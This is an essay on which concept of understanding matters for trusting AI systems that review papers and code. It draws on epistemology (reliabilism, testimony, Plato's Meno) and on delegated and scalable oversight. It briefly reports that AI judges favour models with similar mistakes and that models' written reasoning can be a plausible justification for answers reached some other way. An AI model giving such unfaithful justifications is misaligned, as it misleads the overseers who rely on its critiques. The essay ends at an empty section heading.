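# Which concept of understanding matters for trusting an AI system's judgments

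## What it means to trust an AI system's judgment

Understanding something is different from being right about it or having heard it from someone reliable. Philosophers have studied that difference since antiquity and still disagree about what understanding is. Their disagreement now matters in practice because people let AI systems review papers, look for faults in software and grade other AI systems' work, often where no person can tell whether the verdict is correct. If such a system understands what it judges, that might be a reason to rely on it. How good a reason depends on what understanding is and how anyone could detect it.

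Suppose a journal uses an AI system to pick out medical studies that draw causal conclusions their data do not support, and to explain what is wrong with them. One study followed 40,000 adults for ten years, found fewer heart attacks among those who took vitamin D pills, and concluded that the pills prevent heart attacks. The system flags this study. The investigators did not decide who took the pills, and they did not measure smoking or exercise. People who take supplements also tend to smoke less and exercise more, so the same figures could turn up even if the pills did nothing.

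A medical study is observational when the investigators do not assign the treatment. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, ran a language classifier over 91,933 abstracts of such studies and found a causal statement in the conclusions of 31.7%. This figure measures only wording, and some of those conclusions may be sound, since a well-designed observational study can support a causal claim. Cautious wording can also mislead, because researchers with causal aims often write "associated", according to *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, an evaluation of diabetes guidelines. Even raters who specialised in causal inference often disagreed about the sentences they assessed in that evaluation.

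So the reviewer cannot do its job by looking for verbs. The word "prevent" is only a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. The flag is right because the study cannot separate the effect of the pills from the effect of not smoking. The reviewer is imaginary, but real models have been tested on a similar task. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three commercial language models could spot misleading presentation of results in 250 cancer trials.

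In this report, a judgment is a verdict on a case, plus any reason the judge gives for it. A critique is a judgment about what is wrong with a piece of work and why, so the reviewer's flag, with its reason, is a critique. When the journal lets the reviewer do checking that editors and referees would otherwise do, that is delegated oversight.

### Why people delegate

People trust an AI system's judgment mostly because there is too much to check. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a leading AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the previous year's number, and that its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people. The organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one AI-written review alongside its human reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and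 Worthington, 2026) calls this the largest deployment to date.

Software teams have the same trouble. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion. The overall trend is easier to believe because *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line.

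A group led by Ruslan Rust gave 15 language models clinical-trial papers that contained deliberate errors. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per manuscript and found between 53% and 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for human reviewers, according to Geekweek Interia's Polish report, *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* The human figure comes from an experiment published in 2008. A journal sent altered trial reports to 607 reviewers, who found on average 2.6 of nine major errors, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*.

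In another old experiment, closer to the study reviewer's own task, 68% of the reviewers of a fictitious manuscript did not notice that its results failed to support its conclusions. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites this as a known limit of peer review. Comparisons between AI and human reviewers should therefore account for how often human reviewers fail to check carefully.

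Unlike volume and speed, difficulty is a problem that hiring more people does not solve. The study may use a statistical method that only a handful of specialists know, or rest on a computation that no referee could repeat. AI researchers discuss this as scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of what a task requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets the strict condition that oversight must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under assessment. Bodkin and later workers in the field can run into problems even before AI systems become that capable.

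 Bodkin and colleagues expect sheer volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output passes beyond what experts can follow.

Delegating evaluation to an AI system also creates a need to evaluate that system. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) had AI generate 1,000 economics papers. They could not afford the skilled labour to review them all, so they used AI for the reviewing too. They then had to find out whether the AI reviewers were any good.

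### Being right, knowing and understanding

Suppose the reviewer correctly flags the vitamin D study for drawing a conclusion that goes beyond its data. The reviewer then has a true belief, or something like one, since philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs at all. But a belief can be true by luck, and even a program that flagged papers by coin toss would be right about many of them.

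A belief is justified if it rests on good grounds, which a lucky guess lacks. The reviewer's verdict is justified if it rests on what the methods section shows about the design rather than on the length of the title. On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief, so if the reviewer correctly believes, on good grounds, that the conclusion fails, then it knows this. Reliabilists focus on whether a reliable process produced the belief.

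Relying on testimony means coming to believe something because someone said so. An editor who rejects the paper on the AI reviewer's word is relying on testimony, and the reviewer may be too. If its training text included a statistician's letter about this study, it could repeat the letter's complaint and be right, with good grounds, without having worked out the problem itself. Philosophers still disagree about how much a listener can gain from testimony.

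Understanding why something is so means grasping the reason for it, beyond knowing that it is so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who memorises a stack of facts from a textbook, and so knows a lot but understands very little. It also recounts a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which someone believes that an arsonist burned their house down when the cause was faulty wiring. They are right that the house burned down but do not understand why.

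The reviewer could fail in this way. It might flag the vitamin D study for having too small a sample, when 40,000 people is enough and the real problem is who chose to take the pills. An editor who checked only whether the verdicts were correct would miss this mistake.

One can also understand a whole subject, such as causal inference in medicine. This kind of understanding comes in degrees and is compatible with some mistakes, since an expert with one false belief about a minor point is still an expert. Philosophers agree much less about what "grasping" involves. Some say it is an ability to do certain things with an explanation, while others say it is a representation of what depends on what.

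### Three questions about AI and understanding

Discussions of AI often shift between three questions without distinguishing them: whether the reviewer understands causal inference in medicine, whether people understand the reviewer, and whether people come to understand medicine through the reviewer.

Much AI policy concerns whether people understand the system. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capabilities and limitations, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act is vague about how deep this understanding must be. They propose a comprehension audit, a kind of oral examination in which people explain, without AI help, the AI research they are responsible for. The worry behind the audit has some basis. Anthropic's model Claude writes roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and InfoQ's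 *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the company, nobody keeps a complete mental model of that code.

Learning through an AI system is a separate matter, and users can end up understanding less than they would have without it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code.

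An AI system's understanding of a subject, people's understanding of the system, and the understanding they gain by using it can vary separately. A short program that flags every paper lacking the word "randomised" is completely transparent but understands nothing. An AI reviewer might have an excellent grasp of causal inference even though nobody knows how it works inside and the editors who rely on it get steadily worse at reading studies. These kinds of understanding are still related. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish understanding *in* language models from understanding *with* them, but agree with the philosopher Emily Sullivan that how far people can understand with a model depends notably on how much understanding there is in it.

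The question here is whether the system itself understands, but that is too loose. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, recommend asking "Does S understand T?" and specifying both S and T. For the study reviewer, S might be a trained model by itself, the model with a search engine and statistical software, or the model and an editor working as a unit, and the answer could differ between them. T is whether a study's design and data support its causal conclusion, which is narrower than medicine as a whole. Chen and colleagues also complain, fairly, that people who report a benchmark score as "understanding" often don't make clear whether the performance constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it.

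### How understanding returned to epistemology

Epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, takes its name from the Greek *episteme*, which translators have usually rendered as "knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts that some scholars have argued for several decades that "understanding" is closer. Knowledge in the modern sense can be easy to acquire and isolated, as when you look out of the window and see that it is raining, but *episteme* was neither. For Aristotle, on Jonathan Lear's reading, it meant grasping a thing's cause or explanation as well as knowing the thing. The Greek standard was also far higher than the everyday standard for understanding, by which people claim to understand why a coffee cup spilled.

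The reason later philosophers turned to single propositions is uncertain. They may have been responding to ancient scepticism, or to the European wars of religion, which made it urgent to sort good claims to knowledge from bad ones. Philosophers took up understanding again at the end of the twentieth century. Catherine Elgin argued that the great achievements of science and art are often meant to provide understanding, and make little sense if we judge them only as knowledge. Linda Zagzebski, who approached the subject through the virtues of a good mind, found it one-sided to study knowledge and neglect understanding and wisdom. Jonathan Kvanvig went further and claimed that understanding, unlike knowledge, is worth more than any of its parts, such as truth or justification.

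Philosophers of science had their own reason for avoiding the concept of understanding. Carl Hempel, who did much to make explanation respectable in the field, distrusted talk of understanding because in his day it suggested a feeling, and a bad explanation can relieve someone's puzzlement as well as a good one. In the 2000s, Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding.

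The study reviewer shows why that argument matters. Language models write fluent explanations, which can give an editor the satisfied feeling that Hempel distrusted, whether or not they are good explanations. De Regt's separation also lets us ask whether a machine understands without first settling whether it feels anything. However, Chen and colleagues note that some recent philosophers think conscious imagination is essential to understanding.

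### The study nobody can check

The case is harder when no later trial can show whether a study's causal claim was true. Researchers often turn to observational studies because a randomised trial would be infeasible or unethical. For example, a study might concern a drug that some women took during pregnancy, which no one will ever assign at random. If the editor can't follow the statistics and the reviewer says the conclusion stands, what would have to be true of the reviewer for the editor to be right to rely on that verdict?

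High scores in other studies are the obvious reason to trust an AI system's judgment, and the best scores are now very high. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that the best model in July 2026 detected 99% of the errors in their main test, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. King and Worthington found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every criterion they measured. But performance depends a good deal on which model the journal picks. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one flaw in each of 200 published articles and found that detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5% across four models.

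But the 99% score comes from papers for which the answers were already known. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that detection fell when a paper contained several errors, and that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to show when a person could safely skip the check. The editor needs to know whether the pregnancy study resembles the test papers in the respect that the reviewer's success depended on. If the reviewer succeeded by working out whether each study had ruled out other explanations, the new study poses a familiar problem. If it relied on a cue that happened to accompany the errors in the test, it would have earned the same score, but its verdict on the pregnancy study could be worthless.

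## True belief and a good track record

An editor who asks whether the study reviewer understands causal inference may be asking for more than the job requires. If its verdicts are nearly always right, the journal will publish sound studies and reject unsound ones, whatever goes on inside the system. On this view, the editor needs only a good track record, meaning a high rate of correct verdicts on past cases with known answers.

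### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates compares a guide who knows the road to Larissa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road it is. Both get their followers to Larissa, and Socrates concludes that true opinion guides action just as well as knowledge. Meno objects that the man who knows will always find the way, while the man with a right opinion will only sometimes do so. Socrates answers that someone whose opinion is always right will always be right.

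Socrates then offers a reason to prize knowledge anyway. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works ran away unless someone tied them down. He says we tie down an opinion by "causal reasoning", in Lamb's translation, which means working out why it is true. This is close to what philosophers now call understanding why.

Plato's image of true opinions as statues that must be tethered is more useful than it seems to someone who denies that trust requires understanding. A tether is useful because it keeps the statue in place, and anything else that kept it there would work as well. A program that always returns the same verdict on the same paper is already stable, though not because it has reasons for its verdicts. It runs into trouble when the papers change, just as a guide who merely has a correct opinion about the route does if a flood washes out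 the road.

### Reliable processes

Alvin Goldman built a theory of justification on a similar thought in 1979. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates the idea with a man called Arthur, who already believes premises that entail a conclusion but believes the conclusion only because he hopes it is true. Arthur's belief is unjustified because wishful thinking, unlike sight, memory and good reasoning, is a poor way of arriving at truths. Goldman didn't specify exactly what share of the beliefs a process produces must be true, though it has to be well above half.

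The theory doesn't require the believer to understand anything. A child can have a justified belief that there is a tree outside without knowing what a tree is made of or how eyes work. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to AI, holding that a system can give justified outputs without understanding the truth, so long as it reliably tracks it.

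Laurence BonJour's objection to reliabilism concerns Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day his clairvoyance gives him the belief that the President is in New York. BonJour thought Norman clearly isn't justified in holding that belief, although a reliable process produced it. Reliabilists have several answers, but the example matters to the editor whichever is best. Even if a reviewer is very reliable, an editor with no evidence of this would be taking a chance by trusting the reviewer. The editor needs some way to find out whether the reviewer is reliable, and a track record is the obvious one.

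Reliabilism suits computers well, because people can't follow most computations step by step. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every part of it that bears on whether the result is justified. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) explain that the steps can go by too fast for anyone to see, or there can be too many to check even with full access. Someone who knows the hardware well can account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody can do that for a large scientific simulation. If justification required accounting for every step, scientists would not be justified in believing the results of such simulations.

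Durán and Formanek's alternative, computational reliabilism, bases trust on four sources of evidence from outside the computation: verification and validation (roughly, checking that the code does what its builders intended and that its results fit the world), robustness analysis, the history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. A track record is only one of the four. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and makes this point more sharply by treating reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet.

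Computational reliabilism still depends on understanding, but the understanding belongs to people. Durán draws a comparison with the microscope, whose makers relied on the laws of optics and whose users know enough to accept or reject what they see. The microscope doesn't need to understand anything because its makers and users do. That is fine for microscopes, but less reassuring when the editor delegates oversight because the journal's experts are too busy or can't follow the statistics. The builders of a climate simulation can also compare its code with equations they wrote down beforehand, whereas nobody wrote down the rules by which a language model judges a study.

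### Proofs that a machine can check

The case against requiring understanding succeeds in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved results that had been open for decades, and proof checkers verified some of the proofs.

A proof checker is a program that reads proofs written in a formal language with an exact grammar. Its small core examines each step and accepts a step only if it follows, by a fixed rule, from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. If one step has a gap, the checker rejects the proof. A reader therefore doesn't need to know whether the author had a deep idea or found the argument after a billion failed attempts.

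The reader still has to trust the core program. Someone also has to make sure the formal statement expresses the question mathematicians were asking, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, and people can read them.

A model doesn't need a good track record to be a good source of theorems if a checker rejects its failed proofs. Even if 999 in 1,000 of its proofs fail, the model and the checker together are a reliable process, and that reliability comes from the checker.

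Nobody has a checker like this for the vitamin D study. Whether smoking and exercise explain the lower rate of heart attacks depends on facts about 40,000 people, some of which the investigators never collected, and no program can derive those facts from axioms. So the editor can't rely on the verdict without trusting the reviewer who gave it.

### What 300 correct verdicts show

Suppose the reviewer judges 300 studies with known answers and gets every one right. Its error rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 300 correct verdicts in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a reviewer that errs more than 1% of the time would pass the test less than one time in twenty. Statisticians would say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%.

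When there are no mistakes, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases. To lower it to 0.1%, the journal would need about 3,000 correct verdicts and no mistakes. One mistake among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

This assumes that the 300 studies are independent draws from the same pool as the studies the reviewer will assess later. Suppose instead that they come in 30 batches of ten near-copies, and that the reviewer gets each batch entirely right or entirely wrong. The journal then has only 30 independent data points, and the bound rises to about 9.5%.

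Even with independent draws, the bound applies only to the pool as a whole, and the error rate for one kind of study within it may be far higher. Suppose one in 200 submissions is a study of drugs in pregnancy. A reviewer that gets all of those wrong and everything else right has a 22% chance of a perfect score on 300 random submissions. Its overall error rate is only 0.5%, but an editor who relies on it for a pregnancy study will get a wrong judgment.

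### When the better score belongs to the worse reviewer

Suppose the journal is choosing between two AI reviewers. The label reviewer flags any study labelled observational and passes everything else. The flaw reviewer looks, somewhat imperfectly, for the flaw itself, which is a causal conclusion that the data cannot support. In the journal's test set, the label matches the flaw in 95% of cases, so the label reviewer scores 95%. The flaw reviewer scores 90%, so the journal picks the label reviewer.

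Later submissions include more observational studies whose designs can support a causal conclusion, and more randomised trials that lost so many participants that the groups are no longer comparable. The label matches the flaw in only 60% of these new papers. The label reviewer now scores 60%, while the flaw reviewer still scores 90% if its skill carries over.

This is distribution shift, where a system is given different kinds of cases from those it was trained or tested on. Even a partial shift can reverse the ranking. If a fraction *f* of submissions are of the new kind, the label reviewer's score is 95 − 35*f*, which drops below 90 once *f* exceeds one seventh.

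The original test did contain a warning. The label reviewer got 50 of the 1,000 test papers wrong, and those were exactly the 50 in which the label was a wrong guide to the flaw. An average over all 1,000 doesn't show this pattern, so a good test of an AI critic has to separate the cue from the flaw. The flaw reviewer's steady 90% is also an assumption. That reviewer might be using a subtler cue of its own, and whether grasping what depends on what helps a judge with unfamiliar cases needs a separate argument.

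Some AI systems have done well in testing and then failed in use. The medical-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

Durán also discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had apparently found a real pattern in the photographs. One of the traits it used was the curvature of the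 mouth, which depends partly on whether someone is smiling.

Durán argues that Wu and Zhang had no justification for believing, from facial traits, that anyone is a criminal, however accurate their network was. This claim is too strong for a reliabilist. If the network had been right about nearly everyone, it would have met the first part of Durán's own definition of a reliable algorithm, that it gives true outputs most of the time. A better objection is that nobody had good reason to expect the network to be as accurate on other photographs. Durán raises this doubt too, but only in a footnote.

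### Where oversight lacks a usable record

A track record is good evidence when people know the answers to the test cases, the new cases resemble the test cases, and the judge errs independently of whatever checks it. Delegated oversight tends to fall short on all three conditions.

Known answers are plentiful in fields where a machine can supply them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, but warned that other tasks might not have seen the same speed-up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)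 reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

At that pace, tests run out. As early as January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that its suite had relatively few tasks left that the latest models could not do, and a test that every model passes can't show which model is better. Replacements are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of inventing the tasks.

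For open-ended work, money doesn't solve the problem, because answers can only be checked against somebody's opinion. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

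AI reviewers may still be good at open-ended criticism. Writing a paper and judging one are different skills, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks. But a model's score on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how well it does hard-to-score ones, such as judging the pregnancy study.

Similarity is hard to define. Conee and Feldman pointed out in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that any belief comes from a process that people can describe broadly or narrowly. Suppose Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree nearby. The process could be perception, vision, or seeing a maple in sunlight, and each has its own success rate. In the same way, the verdict on the pregnancy study could come from judging medical papers, observational studies, or observational studies of drugs that doctors prescribe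 selectively. The journal may have an excellent record for the first description and none for the last.

One answer, which Jack Lyons has developed most fully, is that the right description follows the procedure the mind actually uses and the conditions that affect how well it works. This seems right for AI reviewers too. Two studies are alike for the label reviewer if they carry the same label, and for the flaw reviewer if their designs leave the same explanations open. So the editor can't rely on scores alone, but has to know something about how the reviewer reaches its verdicts to tell which past cases count.

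Goldman's reply to the generality problem is less demanding. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her shots at the local gym. He can reasonably conclude that she has a reliable technique, even if he can't describe it. That conclusion is reasonable for shots at that hoop, but a description of her technique would help him judge whether she would do as well outdoors in a strong wind.

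Records also go out of date. Weather forecasts are more reliable than they were twenty years ago, so a forecaster's whole history understates how far to trust tomorrow's forecast. If a company replaces the model behind an AI reviewing service, the service's old record covers only the old model, and the new one may be better overall but worse at reviewing some kinds of study.

A check is clearly not independent when a system checks itself. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. She repeatedly notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, then concludes that the gauge is accurate. She could never have found it wrong, because she relied on the gauge to tell her how full the tank was. A journal would repeat her mistake if it tested an AI model against answers established by a closely related model. If both models give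 the same wrong answers for a tenth of the studies, the tested model can score 100% while being right about only 90% of them.

Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of flawed studies. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of flawed studies. If they always miss the same ones, both will miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5%.

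Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Two reviewers that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of yes-or-no cases even if their errors are independent, so they counted only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would predict. They found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

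The models in that work are now old, and the trend may not have continued. Still, developers train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, so shared blind spots would not be surprising. If three AI reviewers all approve the pregnancy study, their agreement may give the editor much weaker evidence than three independent reviews would.

### The reliabilist's reply

A reliabilist can accept all these difficulties. They show that evidence of reliability is often scarce, not that something besides reliability matters. If a reviewer that understands causal inference is more likely to be right about the pregnancy study, then signs of understanding are evidence of reliability on untested cases and have no other value. If two reviewers are equally reliable on every kind of study the journal will ever receive, an editor who wants correct verdicts has no reason to pay extra for the one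 that understands.

Reasons can be right or wrong just as verdicts can, so a reliabilist can score both and ask for a reviewer with a good track record on each. This lets the reliabilist respond to the objection that correct verdicts are not enough because authors also act on the reasons in a critique. If the reviewer correctly rejects the vitamin D study but blames the sample size, the investigators may recruit another 40,000 people and repeat their mistake. Plato similarly complains that Themistocles and other statesmen who governed well by good opinion alone could not make anyone else like themselves.

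This reply is hard to fault as an account of what the editor ultimately wants. It also sets a demanding standard for any theory of understanding meant to help with delegated oversight. The theory must identify something that an examiner can detect before anyone knows the right answer, and that makes correct verdicts on unfamiliar studies more likely.

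## Testimony and expert authority

An editor who can't check the reviewer's verdict on the pregnancy study can only accept it on trust or disregard it. People constantly take each other's word for things. Patients learn their blood type from a nurse, and hardly anyone who knows the distance to the Moon has measured it. Who understands the study may not matter if an editor can get everything worth having this way, but several philosophers think nobody can get understanding from another person's say-so.

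### What telling can give

According to Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, a hearer can gain knowledge from testimony only if the speaker knows the thing in question. The hearer also needs enough background to understand the words and must regard the speaker as trustworthy. Reductionists think the hearer needs positive reasons to trust the speaker, while non-reductionists think it is enough to have no reason for doubt.

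In another version of Pritchard's burned-house case, testimony passes on knowledge but not understanding. This time the owner understands how faulty wiring caused the fire. When his young son asks why their house burned down, the owner tells him it was the wiring. The boy now knows the cause, but he doesn't understand why the house burned down because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

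Zagzebski and the philosopher Alison Hills think that understanding in general resists telling. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To understand why something is so, a person has to grasp how it is connected with the reasons for it.
2. Nobody can do this grasping for anyone else.
3. People who learn something from testimony rely on the speaker's thinking in place of their own.
4. So testimony can't give anyone understanding.

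Zagzebski allows that a good teacher can recreate the conditions in which understanding arises and hope that the student acquires it. Testimony can then help create those conditions, but students must reach the understanding themselves.

Pritchard's example shows only that one sentence isn't enough for a child who knows nothing about electricity. An electrician who heard the same sentence would understand at once. Boyd argues that hard cases have misled philosophers, and that testimony can directly give people any understanding that is easy for them, given what they already know.

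In a later paper, *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd argues against the third premise. Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, but he orders cuttlefish in a restaurant because he doesn't know they are intelligent. His sister Audrey tells him he shouldn't, because cuttlefish are really smart. Sascha now understands why he shouldn't eat them, since her remark fits into a set of reasons he already had. Boyd calls testimony cooperative when the hearer relies significantly on their own earlier thinking, and predominantly deferential when they rely on it very little.

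A defender of Zagzebski can reply that Sascha did the grasping himself and that Audrey only supplied a missing fact. Boyd answers that the understanding still depends on the speaker's word. For example, a girl whose mother tells her that hitting her brother is as wrong as hitting her sister would lose both the belief and the understanding if she stopped trusting her mother. Much of the remaining dispute is about who gets credit for the understanding. Both sides agree that the hearer needs some prior grasp of the subject and must be given a reason that connects with it.

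### Verdicts and critiques

If the reviewer returns the vitamin D study with the single word "reject", the editor may know that the study is flawed, but is in a worse position than Pritchard's child, who was told the cause. If the reviewer adds that people who take supplements tend to smoke less, and that the investigators never measured smoking, an editor who knows how such differences can distort a comparison will see the problem immediately, while one who doesn't will have learned another fact on trust. The same critique can therefore be cooperative testimony for one editor and deferential testimony for another.

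*Moral testimony* (Hills 2019) distinguishes transmission from propagation. Transmission is the ordinary kind of learning from testimony, which gives second-hand knowledge, while propagation is a way of teaching that gives the learner first-hand knowledge. A bare verdict can only transmit knowledge, but a critique can propagate it if the editor can follow the critique.

Following the critique's reasoning also reduces how much the editor has to take on trust. The editor can check the methods section to see whether the investigators assigned the pills and whether they recorded smoking, and can look up whether supplement users smoke less. Once the editor has confirmed these points, the objection stands even if the reviewer is usually wrong.

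An approval is harder to check than a reported flaw, because a reviewer can't point to the absence of flaws. If it reports that the pregnancy study's conclusion stands, it can list the alternative explanations it considered and say why each one fails. The editor may be able to follow every item but still has to trust that the list is complete. This is a problem for delegated oversight, because a journal that publishes a bad study has usually relied on somebody's approval.

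Hills's main concern is ethics, where there is a separate reason to want understanding. Boyd borrows an example from Paulina Sliwa in which Sam sees a child drowning, can't decide whether a rescue is worth ruining his new suit, and phones a friend, who tells him to save the child. Sam does the right thing, but we would like him to have done it for the reason that made it right. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes one explanation of what is wrong with trusting moral testimony, which is that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it in their own judgments. This doesn't apply to the statistics of a drug study, where an editor does nothing morally wrong by deferring to a reliable statistician.

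### Can an AI system testify?

The discussion so far has treated the reviewer as a speaker, and many philosophers would object. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and an intention is a mental state. Bell presumes that current AI systems have none, but acknowledges that some philosophers disagree. One response is to revise the concept of testimony or coin a new one for AI. Bell prefers to keep the concept and treat an AI system as if it were a human testifier when the comparison helps to answer a question, as scientists do with models. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but never a credible testifier of the standard kind.

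Whether an AI reviewer counts as a testifier could affect what an editor needs before believing it. The non-reductionist philosopher Tyler Burge holds that a hearer may accept whatever someone presents as true, if it is intelligible, unless there are stronger reasons not to. This might allow the editor to believe the reviewer by default if it is a testifier, but if it is more like a thermometer, the editor first needs evidence that it works.

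A hearer's initial right to believe a speaker matters little in practice, because what the hearer finds out about the speaker can easily outweigh it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You may have some right to believe him, but then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. An editor deciding whether to accept a study therefore has to investigate the reviewer, whether or not hearers have an initial right to believe.

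Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a more radical objection in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe a language model as taking a random walk through language. It assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment based on the text so far, picks one, and repeats. They argue that nothing in this procedure separates true continuations from false ones, so the model has no beliefs to report and can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which users feel that they know something although nobody has judged it. They think this harm persists even when the answers are accurate.

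The random walk is a fair description of how a model produces text, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at its probabilities, which is where any understanding would have to be. To predict the next line of a correct proof, a system may have to work out the proof. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also deny that language models do any genuine reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the theorems that AI systems proved the following year. Their worry about users is sounder. It applies most clearly to an editor who forwards a model's verdict without reasons, and much less to one who has checked the model's critique against the paper's methods section.

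Marchal and colleagues, who think it is enough for outputs to track the truth, leave the question of belief open. They set three conditions for trusting an AI system as a source of knowledge:

- **Demonstrable competence.** Experts should test the system against agreed standards for its field before anyone relies on it. It should be able to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, to explain why a debate exists, and to keep up as the facts change.
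- **Falsifiability.** The system should present its claims in a form that lets others prove them wrong. It should lay out its evidence, show how much weight it gave to conflicting findings, and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
- **Epistemically virtuous behaviour.** The system should avoid false statements, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its views in the light of evidence. What counts is that it reliably behaves this way, whatever its internal states.

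The falsifiability condition would help the editor most with the pregnancy study. If the reviewer says its approval would no longer hold had doctors given the drug mainly to women who were already seriously ill, the editor can ask a clinician whether that happened. But the condition is hard to meet, because a system can produce a plausible justification for an answer it reached in some other way. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning of current models is often a justification of this kind.

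These conditions bring back much of what truth-tracking was supposed to make unnecessary, because an editor who wants evidence that the reviewer tracks the truth will end up examining the reviewer's reasons. Marchal and colleagues write that if AI systems come to outperform human knowledge in some area, evaluators will have to look less at accuracy and more at whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. The editor in the pregnancy study case is already in that position.

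### The model as a hearer

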